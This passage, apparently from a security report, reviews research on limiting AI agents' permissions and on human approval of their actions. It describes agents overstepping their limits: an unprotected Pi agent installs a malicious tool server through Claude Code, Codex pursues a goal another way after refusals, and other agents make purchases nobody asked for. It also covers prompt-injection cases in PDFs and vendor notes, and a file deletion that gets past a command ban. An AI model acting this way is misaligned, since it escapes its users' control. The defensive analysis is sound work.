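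Removing permissions one at a time also doesn't find the smallest workable set. If an agent has two editing tools, it can work without either one, but not without both. Checking every combination of 40 permissions would take 2⁴⁰ runs, more than a trillion.

A company could adapt the method for the invoice agent by replaying last quarter's invoices on a copy of the accounting system. If the agent still makes every payment correctly without permission to edit supplier records, it didn't need that permission for those invoices. A correction that comes up once a year probably won't be in the sample.

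### When there is no single minimum

Guidance to grant an agent "the minimum" access assumes that there is a single minimum. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) checks this assumption against the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish for their services. The paper counts one grant as smaller than another only if it allows a strict subset of the other's operations. Two grants can therefore both be minimal, even though each allows an operation that the other doesn't.

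A task can have more than one minimum permission, depending on which risk an engineer wants to limit. For example, an agent may need to read basic project information in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service. One permission that allows this covers 286 operations in 10 services, including changes to BigQuery data. Another is read-only but covers 565 operations in 27 services. An engineer worried about damage would choose the read-only permission, while one worried about leaks might choose the narrower one.

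Xu found no single minimum permission for about 30–33% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's business services, but for only 3.2% of comparable Google tasks. Xu generated these tasks from the structure of the tables, so the rates for real agents could be quite different. Microsoft rates permissions by privilege level, from 1 to 4, but these ratings often don't help engineers choose between them. In the two main types of access, 67% and 74% of the pairs that Xu's method couldn't rank had the same level. In one pair at level 4, one permission reaches 355 endpoints (addresses where programs send requests) and the other reaches 11.

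### Automating the choice

Some systems try to predict which permissions a task will need before it starts. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, trained a small language model to read a task description and choose from 15 permissions. Noyan used 600 tasks from an invented company with six departments, with 100 of them as the test set.

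The small model granted at least one unnecessary permission on 23% of the test tasks and withheld a necessary one on 21%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model, granted too much on 42% and too little on 11%. Before the experiment, Noyan had set a standard for practical use, which neither model met at any setting. It required that fewer than 10% of tasks lack a necessary permission and that average precision (the share of granted permissions that were correct) be at least 90%.

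Even so, limits for each task removed much more access than limits for each role. Noyan weighted permissions by risk and found that departmental limits alone removed 27.9% of the total, compared with 84.4% after the task predictions were applied. Both figures include permissions removed by mistake, so they need to be read alongside the 21% of tasks that lost access they needed. An attacker who can change the task description can also make the model grant more access.

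Another approach is to generate rules about an agent's actions. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language in which each rule specifies a triggering action, a condition and a response. For example, one rule holds a bank transfer for the user's confirmation unless the recipient is a verified family member. The researchers wrote some rules themselves and generated others with OpenAI's o1, a much older model than today's.

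For simulated household robots, they report that the rules o1 wrote had a recall of 70.96%. Recall is the share of truly hazardous actions that the rules stop:

recall = hazardous actions stopped / all hazardous actions.

At that rate, the rules would stop about 71 of every 100 hazardous actions. The paper also gives a precision of 95.56%, which would mean that about 96 of every 100 actions stopped were hazardous. But elsewhere it describes the same figure as the share of risky cases stopped, which would be recall. Because the two descriptions conflict, neither percentage is a very firm estimate.

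The individual mistakes are easier to interpret. One rule about candles did not check whether the robot was holding a lit one. Another did not treat heating a kettle full of wine as unsafe. A vague instruction to prevent unsafe pouring became a ban on all pouring, even to water a houseplant.

With the researchers' own rules, the robot completed no hazardous tasks in any of ten categories, and its success on safe tasks fell only from 58.62% to 54.26%. The same software applied both sets of rules, which suggests that the weakness was in the content of the generated rules. But the researchers knew from the test collection which kinds of hazard to expect, and someone writing rules for a new agent wouldn't.

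Letting users write an agent's permission rules may not improve protection against overreach. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared people who wrote a permission policy in advance with people who approved actions step by step. In its initial sample, the policy group blocked 25 percentage points less overreach. The policy group had only 16 people, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 to 40 points, but the difference is surprisingly large.

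### Which component refuses the request

Once someone has chosen the limits, several components can enforce them. Each can refuse only what it can observe.

| Control | What refuses the request | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tool allow list | The harness | Harmful use of a permitted tool |
| Short-lived task credential | The credential issuer or the service | Misuse before the credential expires |
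| Sandbox | The operating system | Misuse of files and credentials inside it |
| Network limit | A proxy, a firewall or the operating system | Data sent to a permitted destination |

A tool allow list is the simplest limit to build. The harness shows the model only the permitted tools and rejects calls to any others. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists four more things to limit: access to tools the current step doesn't need, the values the agent passes to a tool, the data the tool returns, and the authority a second agent inherits. If the only limit on the invoice agent is a list that permits "payments", the harness will accept any payee and any amount.

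Task credentials allow access to be refused closer to the data. In the arrangement OpenAI recommends, the clerk's request creates a task token that records who asked, which agent is running and what the task permits. The harness exchanges this token for a short-lived credential that works for one resource and one kind of action, such as reading approved invoices. If the agent asks for payroll access, the issuer refuses the exchange. A system also rejects a credential that has expired or was issued for a different system.

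This works only if the system checks every request, a principle that Zhang and colleagues call complete mediation. If it checked only at login, the agent could continue after its authority had ended. OpenAI points out that stopping an agent may leave its credentials valid, and that revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way. A team therefore has to test both stopping the agent and revoking its credentials. Expiry limits how long a stolen credential is useful, but an agent can still do harm before then, for example by paying the wrong account within seconds.

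Engineers can also keep the credential away from the agent. McKerchar's *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a guide from the security company Sophos, describes a separate process that adds the credential to each request on the agent's behalf. If the agent can still choose the address, though, a hijacked agent could have the process send the credential to an attacker's server. A tool with a fixed form prevents this, because the agent only fills in a few values, such as an invoice number, and the separate process makes the call to a preset address. However, someone has to define every such tool, and the agent can't explore an unfamiliar service by itself.

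A sandbox restricts which files and programs an agent can use. The harness sets the limits through the operating system when the agent starts, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, then blocks anything outside them. McKerchar notes that many harnesses include a sandbox but leave it off until the user enables it. He considers sandboxes a weak guarantee because some agents have escaped them and because they can't prevent misuse of the credentials an agent needs.

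Network limits restrict where the agent can connect. The invoice agent might be allowed to reach only the accounting system, the bank and the company that runs its model, so an instruction to upload files elsewhere would fail. A research agent that has to browse unfamiliar websites can't work with such a short list. Secure settings can also be difficult to get working. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering*, the July 2026 study, found that Claude Code lost its connection until the allow list included an outside monitoring service. In Codex, the network filter conflicted with the product's own, and the researcher never got it to work.

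### Tests of controls in the harness

That study also measured the effects of the other controls. The researcher ran 23 tests based on OWASP's agentic Top 10 on Claude Code and Codex, both set to allow every action, and then repeated them with a sandbox, a ban on certain commands, a content filter and a scanner for skills, which are downloadable packages of instructions for agents. The researcher then built similar controls, except the content filter, into SHarD, a modified version of an open-source harness called Pi that installs with one command.

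Each test scored 1 for a pass, 0.5 for a mixed result and 0 for a failure. The table gives the scores before and after the controls as percentages.

| Agent | Command ban | Sandbox | Skill scanner | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 50 → 100 | 58.3 → 100 | 58.3 → 100 | 60.9 → 87.0 |
| Codex | 50 → 50 | 50 → 83.3 | 16.7 → 75 | 45.7 → 69.6 |
| Pi, then SHarD | 50 → 100 | 66.7 → 100 | 58.3 → 100 | 52.3 → 78.3 |

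The study's "adjusted score" of 100% for SHarD excludes the content filtering tests. The percentages also rest on very few tests, apparently two for the command ban and six for the sandbox, so the command ban's rise from 50% to 100% is one extra pass. The researcher designed the tests to show whether a control worked at a basic level, not how well it would resist a persistent attacker. The results are reasonable evidence that a company can package these controls for many developers without breaking them, but they can't establish how much safer the agents became.

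SHarD checks each command the agent sends through its command-line tool and blocks the two standard commands for deleting files and folders. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* acknowledges that a determined agent could get around this by making the same request to the operating system another way. For example, a short program that deletes the file would not match the banned text. The sandbox applies to every program the agent starts, so rewording the command doesn't help if the file is outside the permitted folders.

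The researcher asked the unprotected Pi agent to install a malicious tool server, which Pi doesn't support. The agent searched the computer, found a copy of Claude Code and installed the server there. A sandbox that confined Pi to its project folder would have blocked this even though nobody had foreseen it, whereas a list of banned commands would have needed an entry for it.

### Permissions that are too coarse

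An engineer can limit an agent's access to a service only as precisely as the service's permissions allow. Many online services use OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorize a program without sharing a password. Its permissions, called scopes, usually name a type of operation. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to send $100 to Bob. The bank can only ask the user to let the agent make transfers, and that permission covers any amount to any recipient.

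Permissions to read data can also be broader than a task needs. According to Xu, listing Google Analytics account summaries is a single operation, but the narrower of the two permissions that allow it covers 73 operations. No setting on the agent's side can narrow Google's permission, but the harness or a fixed-form tool can refuse the other 72 operations.

A spending cap is better than no limit, but it doesn't authorize every payment below it. Sharma and colleagues point out that a $500 cap doesn't permit an agent to pay $499 when the user said $100. Narrower scopes can't fully solve this because some values don't exist yet when the user grants permission, such as "a quarter of my balance," which depends on what the bank reports later.

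In an alternative called PAuth, each service uses a language model to translate the user's task into the exact call it should receive, including any calculation. Ordinary code then compares the agent's call with the expected one and asks the user about any mismatch. Values from other services carry digital signatures, so the agent can't change them undetected. In tests, PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 altered calls.

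Those results assume that the user's request is unambiguous, and the researchers wrote the test set themselves. Every participating service would also have to adopt the system and run a model to translate tasks. For now, when a service has coarse permissions, most engineers will have to put their own narrower tool in front of it.

### Harmless permissions that become harmful together

Even narrow permissions can be dangerous in combination. The invoice agent might be allowed to open supplier PDFs, read the company's bank details and send email. Each permission is reasonable for the agent's work, but with all three, an instruction hidden in a PDF can get the agent to email the bank details to an attacker. Willison calls this combination of untrusted content, private data and outside communication the "lethal trifecta".

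A review that considers one permission at a time will miss risks that arise only when permissions are combined. Reviewing combinations takes much more work, since 40 permissions form 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. One IBM team addressed a single pair by banning the use of a confidential database and Google Search together. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that can bypass limits set at a higher level because it has both command-line access and an unrestricted network connection.

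The Agents Rule of Two, as McKerchar summarizes it, is a rule of thumb that an agent should do at most two of three things: process untrusted inputs, access sensitive systems, and change something outside itself. An invoice agent that reads suppliers' files, uses financial records and makes payments does all three. The company using it would have to split the work between agents that can't pass hostile text to each other, or add an independent check before the payment.

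Removing a permission partway through a task may not be enough. If the agent reads confidential records, loses access to them and then gains access to email, the records are still in its context. Parkinson and colleagues therefore propose that the credential issuer keep a record of every kind of access the agent has had since the session began. Each request for more access has a price, which the issuer multiplies by

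1/(1 − *φ*),

where *φ* is the share of a forbidden combination that the session has already acquired. For the three properties in the Rule of Two, the multiplier is 1.5 after one and 3 after two. The issuer refuses the third at any price. The agent can see these prices when it plans, but the refusal doesn't depend on its cooperation. The proposal hasn't been tested, and it can't follow data that an agent passes to an unrelated one.

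Noyan tested the bans on combinations in the invented company's written policy. Without the task predictions, the bans removed 11.5–13.6% of the risk-weighted access in three departments but also blocked 6–31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. With the predictions, they added no measurable benefit. Noyan applied the bans before each task began, to everything the task might use, and concludes that software should instead apply them as the agent works, with more finely divided permissions.

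### Rules that only the model reads

Many developers write an agent's limits in plain language and assume it will follow them. In *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, Yan (2026) examined 481 public CLAUDE.md files, the instruction files for Claude Code, retrieved from GitHub in August 2026. A program extracted 4,661 passages containing words such as "must" or "never", and a language model classified 870 of them as security rules. Yan then checked whether a built-in control in Claude Code could enforce each rule without extra code.

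About 4.4% of the rules (95% confidence interval 2.6–6.7%) had a matching control under the strictest standard, which required the control to cover the whole rule, including its conditions and who had to approve an exception. Under looser standards, the share was 14–17%. Two security practitioners independently checked a sample of 180 passages and agreed on 111 of the 115 rules that both considered security-related, so the difference between these shares comes mainly from how complete a match has to be.

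Claude Code can enforce the rule "Never run npm publish" by blocking that command, which releases a software package. No built-in control can enforce "Never put customer secrets in logs", because none can recognize a secret in the text of a log. A simple block is also too broad for "Run npm publish only when cutting a release", because it would stop legitimate releases.

The other rules may still be enforceable, because Yan's 4.4% figure excludes controls that need custom code, such as a program that scans for passwords before code leaves the computer. Yan also didn't check which controls the developers had switched on, so the share of rules with an active control could be even lower. The files weren't a random sample, and the extraction found only about two-thirds of the security rules in a set of files that a practitioner read in full. It still seems sound to conclude, as the study mainly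 does, that most of these rules have no built-in equivalent and that developers can't tell from the file which ones do.

A rule in CLAUDE.md is not an access control, because if the model makes a call that breaks the rule, the harness will run it unless a separate control blocks it. A deny setting is one such control. It takes effect after the model has produced the call, so it works regardless of why the model made the call.

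Engineers can test whether a limit is enforced outside the model by replacing the model with a short script that always requests the forbidden action. If the request succeeds, the limit depended on the model's behaviour.

Labels and training can also make agents less likely to use more access than a task needs. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) tested eight models on 544 scenarios and found that labelling each tool with its privilege level reduced unnecessary use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, or half. Irrelevant labels in the same format had no such effect. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) trained a small model to use less access and reduced excess use by about 7 points in a study of 400 tasks. Both papers recommend these methods as additions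 to enforced limits, not replacements.

### A permitted payment for an unauthorized contract

Even with all these controls, the invoice agent could still renew the document-signing subscription. The allow list includes the payment tool, the credential permits payments, and the network allows a connection to the bank. None of these controls checks whether the company has agreed to another year of the service.

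A payment request doesn't include whether the payment would commit the company to something new. It typically contains a payee, an amount, an account and a date, which can be the same for a renewal as for a bill the company already owes. Narrower limits on those values would block some legitimate bills without identifying new commitments.

A payment tool that accepts only approved invoice numbers would block the renewal. But the person who approves invoices would then make the decision, and could still approve a renewal by mistake.

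PAuth would probably refuse the renewal too, because a request to pay this week's approved invoices doesn't imply a new contract. But if the clerk had asked the agent to "keep invoice processing running", the model that translates the task would have to infer whether that included the renewal. This is the intent validation problem again, and an access rule can only enforce the model's interpretation.

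### Rating the choice of limits and their enforcement

A control gets the rating "enforceable" when it covers every route to the action. To test this, an engineer can use the script that replaces the model to try a forbidden deletion through the command line, a short program and a second agent, then confirm that each attempt fails and permitted work still succeeds. An attacker can't get past such a control by rewording an instruction, but might do so through an overlooked route or a software bug. SHarD's command ban passes this test for its own command-line tool but not for deletion in general.

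The instruction to grant an agent only "the minimum required" access is aspirational. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes it more demanding by asking that an agent's scope adjust "as the task evolves", but doesn't say how to tell whether the scope is right at each step. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* states that the field has no agreed criteria for evaluating least privilege. It suggests measuring wrongly refused actions, user burden and delays, as well as attacks prevented.

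Some narrower versions are measurable. For example, a team could require that an agent complete 200 representative tasks, and that removing any one of its permissions cause at least one task to fail. Because agents vary from run to run, the team would have to repeat each test and report the success rate. It would also need to rerun every test after changing the model or tools, since a new model may do the same work differently.

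## Asking a person to approve an agent's actions

Unlike an access rule, a manager can tell a new contract from an old bill, provided that the harness asks for approval and the request makes the difference clear. The manager can also authorize the subscription renewal by approving it, which no filter or judge can do. Most agent products can ask for approval in some form, but researchers have only recently begun to measure how often people notice a bad request.

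### From trigger to decision

For the invoice agent, an approval might work as follows.

1. Before the agent starts, an administrator lists the actions that need approval, such as payments above a limit and payments without an approved invoice.
2. The model proposes a payment to the document-signing service. The harness finds that it matches the list and holds it.
3. The harness shows a reviewer the payee, the amount and, ideally, the fact that the payment commits the company for another year.
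4. The reviewer checks what they can, for example by opening the vendor's notice or calling the person who manages the contract, and then allows or refuses the payment.
5. The harness records the decision. It either runs the call or tells the agent that the reviewer refused.

The first step, listing the actions that need approval, matters most because the reviewer never sees an unlisted action. Vendors, administrators and users can all contribute to the list. In Claude Code, for example, Anthropic exempts tools that only read or search from approval, and users can add their own exemptions.

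How much a reviewer can verify depends on the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. Approving a routine-looking request to run a project's setup script allows any code in the script to run. A request can also misrepresent the action that will run, so the harness should build the request from the actual tool call and ask for approval again if anything changes.

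After a user refuses an action, an agent may pursue the same goal another way. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study of software practitioners, describes an interviewee who refused several requests from Codex during a debugging session. Codex stopped asking and continued with a different approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether this complied with the refusals. The study recommends letting users choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. For example, a manager who refuses the renewal payment probably also doesn't want the agent to renew on the vendor's website with a stored card.

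### Approving actions, plans or exceptions

The harness can request approval before every action that might change something. This gives the reviewer the most chances to intervene, but it produces the most requests, and each shows only one step.

The agent can also submit a plan, which the user approves once. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to run individual actions. Plans are rarer and describe a purpose, so people may find them easier to judge. But users can also reject a plan because they prefer another way of doing the work, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they spot danger. A plan also can't include what the agent hasn't discovered yet. The invoice agent, for example, would submit its plan before it found the lapsing subscription.

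Checkpoints partway through a task can help with that. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 people from a university community tried confirming both during a task and at the end. Salerno and colleagues report that participants preferred checkpoints during the task, since an early mistake can otherwise spoil everything after it.

With approval by exception, ordinary code allows routine actions and the harness sends only the rest to a person for approval. Payments that match an approved invoice would go through automatically, but a manager would review the renewal. This sharply reduces the number of requests, but someone has to write a rule that recognizes the exceptions.

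Finally, a person can review the work after the agent has finished. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 52.3% of respondents said they do this. Reviewing afterwards works well for edits to a document with a saved earlier version, but it is much less useful for a payment, because the money may be gone by then.

### The same request on four different screens

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the approval screen matters. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor summary totals only. A note from a vendor contains a planted instruction, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

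The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers and assigned 20 to each of four screens. Each volunteer decided on six harmless and six harmful requests.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
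| Same facts, with the relevant steps linked and the effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information clearly helped. The advantage of the linked version over the plain log is less certain, because the adjusted difference of about 8 percentage points has a 95% interval that includes zero. When a violation depended on several intermediate steps, people made as many mistakes with the linked version as with the plain log.

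Someone also has to build the software that supplies the linked facts. Hossain and colleagues' version tracks which files the agent made from which sources. In a separate test, it detected 89.2% of violations, and a reviewer who relies on its summary is unlikely to notice the rest.

These volunteers had no other work to do, and half of the requests they saw were harmful. An accounts manager has other work and might see hundreds of legitimate requests before a harmful one, so a company's catch rates would probably be lower than those in the experiment.

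### How practitioners say they handle requests

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then ran a survey based on the interviews. Of the 115 respondents, 107 answered the questions about permissions, for which they could choose several answers.

| Answer | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim requests | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
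| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Check requests to write, delete or gain privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| More likely to grant read-only access | 98.1% |
| Less likely to grant a request that doesn't fit the task | 67.3% |
| Would never grant access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| Would never grant full administrator rights | 56.1% |

The answers suggest that practitioners look for signs of risk, such as a deletion or a request that seems unrelated to the task, and pay less attention to the rest. This is a sensible way to handle a long list, but it gives little protection against a harmful request that looks routine, like the email to the auditor.

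Familiarity and deadlines reduce attention further. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests". Another said they read nothing when work was due in three hours. Salerno and colleagues conclude that a tool shouldn't treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only reflect fatigue or a deadline.

The percentages are self-reported and probably overstate how careful the respondents are. For example, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, but fewer than half said they read the requests carefully. The researchers recruited through their own contacts, social media and online forums, so people with strong opinions about agents may be overrepresented.

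### Permission systems in research and in products

Users who tire of requests need another way to stay in control. Michael and Roesner examined 21 research proposals that let users set an agent's permissions. Twelve of the proposals try to reduce the work for users, often by accepting rules in plain language or predicting them. Eleven define the rules formally, and twelve enforce them deterministically, but none fully achieves all three.

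Only three of the proposals rely on asking the user to decide while the agent works. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, so a user could be unable to undo a hasty choice.

Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. Four of them asked for approval at least some of the time. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action covered by a permission setting, and users could not approve anything in advance. Its agent mode, which works in a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser. It opened Gmail without asking permission, which chat mode had to do.

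Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, kept folder permissions for too long. The researchers found no way within the app to withdraw a session's access to a folder once a user had granted it, and reopening an old session restored that access.

Michael and Roesner conclude that commercial agents tend either to ask users for approval constantly or to make automatic decisions that users can barely see or control. Their cases show that an approval screen can make users feel more in control than they are. The study covered only two companies' products, which can't represent the whole market, and the researchers couldn't inspect the code.

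### When people approve what nobody asked for

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* reports an experiment on whether setting rules in advance works better than asking the user repeatedly. The 113 participants, all in the United States and none in the software industry, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

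One group was asked to approve every action. In the second, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest, including all seven overreaching ones, to the participant. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| Group | People | Overreaching actions blocked | Overreaching actions approved when the agent asked |
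|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | 34 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Model screens first | 44 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| User's own rules | 35 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The user-written rules blocked the least overreach. In the full sample, after adjustment, the third group blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the first (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Its 14.5-point gap with the second group was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

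The rules failed mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which left the decision for later. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in this group, a person had explicitly approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically. In the other two groups, a person had approved every overreaching action that ran.

It is unclear why people with their own rules approved more. They saw only the actions they had marked "ask", so their requests weren't quite comparable with the other groups'. They may also have felt that their rules already protected them, but the experiment didn't test this. All three groups reported feeling similarly in control.

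Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. An action counted as overreach if the assigned task didn't call for it, but a traveller might still want a lounge pass, and nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. However, participants also approved the action in 24 of the 56 cases where they had said beforehand that the assistant should never take it, which is harder to explain this way. The money and messages weren't real, so people may have been more relaxed than they would be with their own.

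### Approval rates and experience

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. By August the figure was 97%. This alone doesn't prove that people had stopped reading the requests, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if only 3% deserved a refusal.

In an Anthropic experiment, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for what looked like an ordinary coding study. Partway through, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it, compared with 89% for Anthropic's automated judge. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

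The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in showing that its judge did better. But the commands were obviously dangerous and the sample was large, so the result is strong evidence that people can miss most of the bad requests hidden among routine ones. The decline over a session is also consistent with approval fatigue.

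Many users stop answering approval requests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Users also interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience, in around 9% of turns, up from 5%. A turn is one stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

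Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That may be partly right, but people most often interrupted to supply technical context or corrections, which has more to do with work quality than safety. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start. Interrupting can work when an agent spends ten minutes on a bad edit, but it offers little protection against actions that finish quickly, such as a payment that takes two seconds.

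### How much review one person can do

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose an agent sends one person 120 requests a day, and a proper review of each takes 20 seconds:

120 × 20 seconds = 2,400 seconds = 40 minutes.

Faced with 40 minutes of this every day, the person reads only 30% of the requests and approves the rest unread. Among those they read, they spot 80% of the bad ones. The share of all bad requests they catch is

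0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24, or 24%.

If five of the day's requests are bad, the person stops about one and approves the other four. This assumes the person is as likely to read a bad request as any other. Someone who chooses to read the risky-looking requests will catch more of the bad ones, unless an attacker has made them look safe.

Twenty seconds is a reasonable guess because it lies between the median times for the two simplest screens in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. With their linked screen, 120 requests would take about 66 minutes. In the simulated day, people who approved every action spent about eight seconds on each.

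By the same calculation, getting the person to read twice as many requests would raise the catch rate from 24% to 48%. A screen that let them spot every bad request they read would raise it only to 30%. A more detailed screen could even lower the catch rate if it takes longer to read and people therefore read fewer requests.

### Measuring the catch rate with planted requests

A company can estimate its real catch rate by planting bad requests among the genuine ones, much as Anthropic's vendor did. The harness occasionally shows a request for an action that should be refused and records the answer. It must never run the action, whatever the person decides. The catch rate is then

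planted requests refused / planted requests shown.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) list planted errors among the ways to support reviewers. They suggest that a reviewer who misses one could take a break, switch tasks or get more training.

One difficulty is that each reviewer sees too few planted requests to measure their refusal rate precisely. One per working day is about 20 a month. If a reviewer refuses five, the measured rate is 25%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 50%. Combining the results of 20 reviewers gives a much better estimate for the team, but is little help in judging any one person. Planting more requests would produce an answer sooner, but would make bad requests more common than in normal work and keep reviewers unusually alert.

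The planted requests must also resemble the errors that the company worries about. A reviewer who reads every request will catch a command to delete everything, but could easily approve a planted renewal that looks like an ordinary bill, because catching it requires understanding the request. Realistic requests have to be written by someone who knows the business, and reviewers will learn to recognize any that are reused.

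As with automated judges, the company also has to count the genuine requests that staff wrongly refuse. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could turn into a performance measure. Staff would then have a reason to look for the tests instead of thinking about the requests.

### The case for people and the problem of scale

The best argument for human approval is that only people can say what they intend. The clerk's request, the vendor's notice and the files the agent can open may not show whether the company wants another year of the document-signing service. Wang and colleagues argue that a person who answers the question expresses their intent directly, which removes the need to infer it. Even if a judge guessed correctly that the manager would want the renewal, the manager wouldn't have agreed to it.

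People can also judge an agent's requests reasonably well under good conditions. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers using the linked screen refused about three-quarters of the harmful requests, even though many of these looked fine on their own.

The opposing argument is that such conditions can't last when a company runs thousands of agents. At 40 minutes per agent, 1,000 agents would need about 83 people reviewing for eight hours a day. If those people read as selectively as the reviewer in the illustration, they would still miss 76% of the bad requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) states that "one reviewer cannot be the oracle for many agents". Its simulation suggests that beyond a certain point, asking more often makes oversight less safe. The paper used model-generated personas instead of human reviewers, so this remains a prediction, but it is consistent with the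 falling refusal rate in Anthropic's test.

Mitchell and colleagues add that people who mostly watch automation get less practice at the underlying work, so over time they become worse at noticing when the automation goes wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. If developers train agents on users' approvals, tired reviewers could reward agents for plans that are easy to skim. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular breaks, rotation between tasks and reviewers who don't benefit from the action they approve, but they did not test these measures on people supervising agents.

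The argument from intent is also weaker at scale. The manager responsible for the signing service knows whether the company wants it, but a reviewer hired to clear requests from hundreds of agents has to infer the manager's wishes from a screen, as a model would. The argument therefore supports asking the right person a few questions that only they can answer, rather than asking anyone to read 120 commands a day, most of which raise no question of intent.

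### Asking only about irreversible or costly actions

A common compromise is to ask for approval only when a mistake could do serious damage or be impossible to undo. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which ordinary rules allow some actions and block others, and a person decides the rest. The designer sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do.

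Requiring approval only for irreversible actions could greatly reduce reviewers' workload. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If the same share applied to the 120,000 daily requests from 1,000 agents, reviewers would see 960 a day, which four people could handle at two minutes each. The share among requests would probably be higher, because the sample includes many calls that only read data, and agents seldom ask for approval of those. A model also made the classifications, and almost half of the calls came from software engineering, where people can undo many changes.

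A person can also catch more bad requests when asked to approve fewer. Suppose, again for illustration, that the person with 120 requests now sees only the 20 riskiest, reads 90% of them and still spots 80% of the bad ones they read. They catch 72% of the bad requests that reach them, compared with 24% before, so they catch more overall as long as the shorter list includes more than a third of the bad requests. If it includes four of the day's five, they stop about three instead of one.

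The result depends on sorting the actions correctly, but the same type of action can be reversible in one case and not in another. Salerno and colleagues point out that deleting a file is minor if the user can restore it and serious if not. They recommend that a request show whether and how the user can undo the action. An action's effect can also depend on earlier steps. Emailing summary totals to the auditor is routine, but an identical-looking email with the raw invoice rows is a leak that no one can reverse.

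Nearly every important action that some agents take is irreversible. The invoice agent's job is to make payments, so requiring approval for every payment would leave the manager with almost as many requests as before. Requiring approval only for large payments would miss the renewal, and an attacker could split a large transfer into small ones. A better rule would require approval for payments that differ from what the company has already agreed to, such as those to a new payee, to a changed bank account or without an approved invoice. The manager could approve the remaining payments as one batch, with the total and any unusual items at the top.

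Actions that people can undo still need some supervision. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* suggests a short countdown before the action runs, during which the user can cancel it. Anthropic now lets its judge decide most actions by default, but still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Leaving most actions to a judge and high-stakes changes to the user is probably the best general policy available, but no experiment has yet compared it with the alternatives in a working company.

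### Rating the approval step and the reviewer

The presence of an approval step is enforceable. An engineer can request each listed action with the same kind of script used for access limits, then confirm that no action runs before someone approves it, that a refusal or an unanswered request blocks it, and that the harness runs exactly the call the reviewer saw. The national agencies' rule against high-impact actions without "prior human approval" can be tested this way once someone lists which actions are "high-impact". No agreed test shows that the list is complete, so that part of the recommendation remains aspirational.

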